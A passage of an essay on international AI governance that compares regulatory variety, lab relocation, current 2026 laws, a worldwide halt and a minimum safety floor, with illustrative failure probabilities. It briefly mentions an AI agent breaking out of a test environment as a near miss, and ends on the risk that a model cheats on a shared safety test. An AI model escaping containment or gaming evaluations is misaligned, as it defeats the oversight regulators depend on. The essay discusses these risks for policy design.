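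Hanson considers whether regulators agree because the usual policy is best, but thinks the details often show otherwise. A commenter objects that aviation rules come from experts who study crashes, so we should expect countries to end up with similar rules. Each view could be right about different industries. Countries also don't always conform. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that Russia and China approved COVID vaccines before Western countries did, although those vaccines were less effective.

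If regulators' mistakes had a correlation of 0.3, 190 countries would be equivalent to only about 3.3 independent regulators. For AI the number could be smaller, because few countries have frontier labs. Hanson adds that when only a few countries can use a new technology, they set the first standards, and cautious regulators elsewhere may later hesitate to depart from them. A funder who wants more policy experiments might therefore do more good by helping one government try something unusual than by persuading ten more to adopt the usual law.

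### What regulators can learn from each other

Different rules are most useful if governments can compare results and then adopt the better rules. In the two-region example, suppose both regions could compare rules safely before building AGI and then choose the right ones 80% of the time. The chance that at least one region fails would drop to 18%, compared with 26.25% if both used strict rules.

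But governments would have to compare something other than catastrophes to learn which rules are right. With one strict and one permissive region, there is a 66.5% chance that neither fails. That chance is the same whichever rules are right, so if neither failed, the probability that strict rules are right would stay at 60%. If only the permissive region failed, that probability would rise to 92%, but by then it might be too late to use the information.

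Regulators can learn more from near misses, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test environment, than from accidents, because near misses happen more often. They need labs to report these incidents and governments to share the reports. Otherwise, a country with strict reporting rules may seem to have the most dangerous AI only because its labs report more problems.

### Leaving a bad regime and escaping a good one

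The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, argues that world government would end "foot voting", in which people choose a government by moving to another country. In the worst case, nobody could escape a global tyranny. This is a good reason not to have a single government, but AI labs could also move to avoid safety rules.

If the lab in the strict region moves to the permissive one, both projects operate under permissive rules. This raises the risk only slightly in the one-failure case, from 33.5% to 34.5%, but in the one-success case it raises the risk from 1.5% to 5.5%. Different rules are then better than strict rules everywhere only if the chance that the lab moves is below 56%.

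A lab can't always escape a law by moving. The EU's *AI Act* (2024) covers companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and giving up European customers to avoid it would be expensive. Laws like this work less well for the most dangerous systems, because a lab might use them only internally, in a country with no such rules. Export controls on chips could help by stopping computing power from moving to lax countries, while leaving people free to move.

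Governments can also loosen their rules without any lab threatening to leave. In May 2026, President Trump canceled the signing of an executive order on voluntary reviews of advanced models because he didn't like parts of it. According to Fortune (2026), he said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China and others. He signed a weaker version in June. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes it as asking companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release.

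*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives other examples of American politicians and lobbyists using the race with China to oppose domestic rules. Senator Ted Cruz warned against burdening developers with "European style regulations", and a tech lobbyist argued that separate state laws would slow the country down. Different rules offer little protection if each government keeps weakening its own to match the weakest.

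### How much the rules differ in late 2026

The EU has the most comprehensive binding law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. An amendment has postponed separate duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties on general-purpose models matter more for existential risk.

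Ferguson doubts that European regulation can have much effect when Europe has essentially only one AI company, Mistral. The law also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, which partly addresses this objection, but only as long as American and Chinese labs think the European market is worth the trouble of complying.

The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums it up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

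The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and their officials have since met with the administration's AI task force (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that they set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Audits could catch careless mistakes, but Gan's model suggests the accord wouldn't slow the race.

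American states have gone further. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Ferguson cites a count of about 370 AI-related measures introduced in state legislatures in 2026, nearly a third of them in Republican-led chambers. In March the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes New York legislator Alex Bores, who accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states.

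Three proposals in Congress would add binding federal powers while leaving stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None has become law.

China's main rules for chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), require providers that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. They also ban content that threatens state power. But they exempt systems that developers haven't offered to the public in mainland China.

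These regimes differ a lot in what companies may sell and what chatbots may say, but much less on the most dangerous stage of development. None of the laws and agreements now in force limits how quickly a lab may make its internal systems more capable. In terms of the two-region example, the world is therefore closer to having permissive rules in both regions than to having one region of each kind.

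The regimes also overlap. A large American lab that sells in Europe has to follow California's law and the AI Act as well as its promises under the accord. These overlapping rules give the lab several chances to catch a mistake, but they don't lead to several labs developing AI under different rules.

### The case for a worldwide halt

If one failed project could ruin everyone, every region that keeps building adds to the danger. A worldwide halt to work on the most capable systems would remove most of that danger while it lasted and give governments time to find out which rules are right. In the two-region example, if a halt raised the chance that both regions adopted the right rules from 60% to 90%, the risk that at least one fails after development resumes would fall from 26.25% to 13.9%.

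The usual objection is that rivals wouldn't comply. In September, Axios quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the US can't stop because "the Chinese won't pause". He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

A halt in only one region could still reduce the risk of catastrophe. If one region stops and the other continues under strict rules, the chance of failure falls from 26.25% to 15%. Even if the second region then switches to permissive rules, the chance is only 20%. The first region would be safer from an accident but would have to trust its rival with the most powerful AI. Bessent's objection is therefore strongest for people who fear Chinese dominance about as much as they fear losing control of AI.

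A rival might also find it harder to pull ahead than Bessent suggests. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks quickly, so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. If Chinese labs depend on American discoveries, an American slowdown would slow them as well. But Chinese labs also make their own discoveries, and a long American pause would give them time to take the lead.

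Whether a treaty could hold also depends on how much damage each side expects from racing. *Against racing to AGI* represents the usual view with illustrative payoffs. Two countries each get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that each country that races also causes 1.5 units of expected harm to both countries.

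| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race | 2.5 | −1 |

With these numbers, a country should hold back if its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, and race if the chance is lower. Inspectors would therefore only need to convince each country that its rival will probably hold back, even if cheating remained possible. If racing caused less than 1 unit of harm, however, each country would gain by cheating even if it trusted its rival, so the treaty would also need penalties.

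Inspectors would probably have to focus on computing hardware, because it is much easier to find than an idea. Cihon and colleagues note that the supply of computing power is highly concentrated and that limits on it would affect almost every use of AI. But better algorithms let labs do more with fewer chips, so a fixed limit would weaken every year. Governments would have to keep lowering it, which would bring more ordinary computing under the treaty.

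AI Impacts lists nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials among technologies that existing institutions have held back for long periods. Several of Hanson's examples of harmful conformity are therefore encouraging for someone who wants a worldwide halt to AI. They also show the risk that a halt meant to last five years might last fifty, even after the reasons for it had disappeared. A treaty that expired unless its members renewed it would reduce that risk but would give each member a regular opportunity to leave.

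Ferguson proposes a less complete agreement, a détente based on AI arms control. He compares the present to the years around the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests and weapons. He sees little sign of such an agreement on AI so far.

### A common floor with different rules above it

Countries could also agree on a few minimum safety rules and decide everything else for themselves. They may already agree on some of the dangers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a Strategic Foresight Group report that finds very different governments worried about the same four extreme risks. Two of them are AI attacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems, and AI help in making biological or chemical weapons.

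A floor might require every frontier lab to protect its model weights, test for these dangers and report serious incidents to other governments. Suppose these requirements cut the chance of failure under the wrong rules from 30% to 15% and left the chance under the right rules at 5%.

| Rules above the floor | At least one region fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| One strict, one permissive | 19.3% | 0.8% |
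| Both permissive | 20.6% | 1.5% |

In this example, every combination with the floor is safer than strict rules everywhere without it, whether every region has to succeed or only one does. The floor also reduces the risk that variety adds. With the floor, having one region of each kind raises the chance of at least one failure by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 7.25 points without it.

It is hard to get countries to accept a floor that makes this much difference. Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between having many members and strict rules. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change had few legal obligations, partly so that the US could join without the Senate's approval, and the US later left anyway. If a weak AI floor cut the 30% risk only to 27%, having one region of each kind would still leave a 31% chance of at least one failure.

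A shared minimum standard could also cause safety checks to fail in every country at once. If every country accepts the same test for dangerous abilities, a model that can cheat on that test will pass everywhere. Countries could reduce this risk by agreeing on what labs have to show and letting each regulator design its own tests. Regulators would have to keep some details of the tests secret from the labs and share the failures they find with each other. They could then require a lab to stop using a model if any one of them found a serious danger, although a regulator could also stop a safe model by mistake or to help its own country's labs.
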